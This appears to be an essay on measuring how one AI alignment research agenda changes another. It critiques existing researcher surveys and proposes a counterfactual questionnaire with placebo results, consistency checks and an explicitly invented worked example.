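No survey of alignment researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked how much one agenda changed another. *Expert Survey* (2025) scores how promising each of 105 research areas is by multiplying ratings of importance and tractability. Only 53 experts took part, and as few as four rated some areas. The scores could help a funder choose between areas, but they don't measure how much one area helped another. An earlier survey, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, found that alignment researchers doubted whether current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. That finding doesn't measure one agenda's effect on another either.

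Mosbach and colleagues came closer, since they asked about a counterfactual and about influence beyond reuse. Among respondents who work outside interpretability, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their mental models of what language models can do. Both could lead researchers to change direction. But the answer "slower" to the counterfactual question could mean slower by a week or by three years. One respondent also complained that the questions were not comparative, because research can be useful without being the best use of limited time.

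Units that look precise don't help if people interpret them differently. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents valued various goods relative to training one more alignment researcher. The organiser disqualified 11 of the 61 responses, mostly because respondents had failed a comprehension question. Readers then argued about what it would mean to improve American AI policy by five percentage points, and one expected any clarification to change their estimates wildly.

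### A questionnaire about one decision

These results suggest asking about something smaller than the value of a piece of research. Most researchers can't say whether a paper was worth 33 or 400 times another, but they may remember what they were planning to do in the spring. The following questions, for the receiving team, use an invented decision to stop working on a method:

1. In March 2025 your team stopped working on method M. When did you decide this, and why?
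2. What else did you consider doing at the time, and what was your second choice?
3. Here are four results. When did you first hear of each one, and from whom?
4. Suppose the researchers behind this result had never done the work, and everyone else had reacted as you would expect. By what date would you have made the same decision anyway? Give a date for which you think the chance is 10%, another for 50% and another for 90%, or say how likely it is that you would never have made it.
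5. What fact, if you learned it, would change that date most?

The first question comes before any list of results because Sempere's briefing may have influenced his participants. The second describes what the team would have done otherwise, and it works equally well for work that the team started and for work that it dropped. The fourth allows for substitutes. It also uses dates, which people can compare more easily than "value". (Stating the delay in weeks made the dispute over human feedback look much smaller too.)

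Two of the four results are placebos, like the uncited patent in the survey of inventors. One placebo is a similar result the team never used, and the other came out after the decision. The estimator doesn't need to claim that any of the four had an influence.

The source team answers the same questions about the same decision in writing, without seeing the receiving team's answers. Its placebo is one of its own results that the receiving team had never heard of. The two teams can talk afterwards, but the estimator should keep both sets of answers.

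Two consistency tests take little effort to add. A week later, the estimator can ask for the chance that the team would have made the decision within six months anyway, and check the answer against the dates. The estimator can also ask when the team would have made the decision without either genuine result. That date should be no earlier than the date with only one removed, unless one of the results was slowing the team down. The two separate delays needn't add up to the joint delay.

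In this invented example, the decision freed five researchers.

| | Receiving team's answer | Source team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay without the result | 3 months | 12 months |
| Delay without the placebo | 1 month | 4 months |
| Difference | 2 months | 8 months |
| Researcher-years redirected | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The correct delay for a placebo is zero, so the second row measures how readily each side gives credit. Subtracting it is a rough correction at best, because it assumes that people exaggerate real and imaginary influences by the same number of months. The estimator should report a range of 0.8 to 3.3 and then look at the answers to question 5. Perhaps the source team didn't know that the receiving team's own experiment had already failed.

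A real case to try is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which researchers at Geodesic Research found that how AI systems appear in a model's training text can affect the model's alignment. They say writings by Alex Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and Joe Carlsmith "heavily influenced our initial interest in the work" and also influenced parts of the experimental design. This is unusually direct evidence of a change of direction, but it doesn't show how large the change was.

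The questionnaire would ask what the team would have studied instead, and when it would have reached the idea without each of the four writers. It should also ask what would have happened without any of them, since their arguments may have been interchangeable. The team credits open-source tools and data with making this kind of research much easier, so question 2 should cover what it could have done without them.

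Sempere estimated that his second experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or very roughly two to four hours per grant. Twenty decisions at that rate would take 40 to 80 hours, which would be manageable for a funder. Getting a complete list of decisions would be harder, since teams may forget the projects they rejected and the people who argued for those projects may have left.
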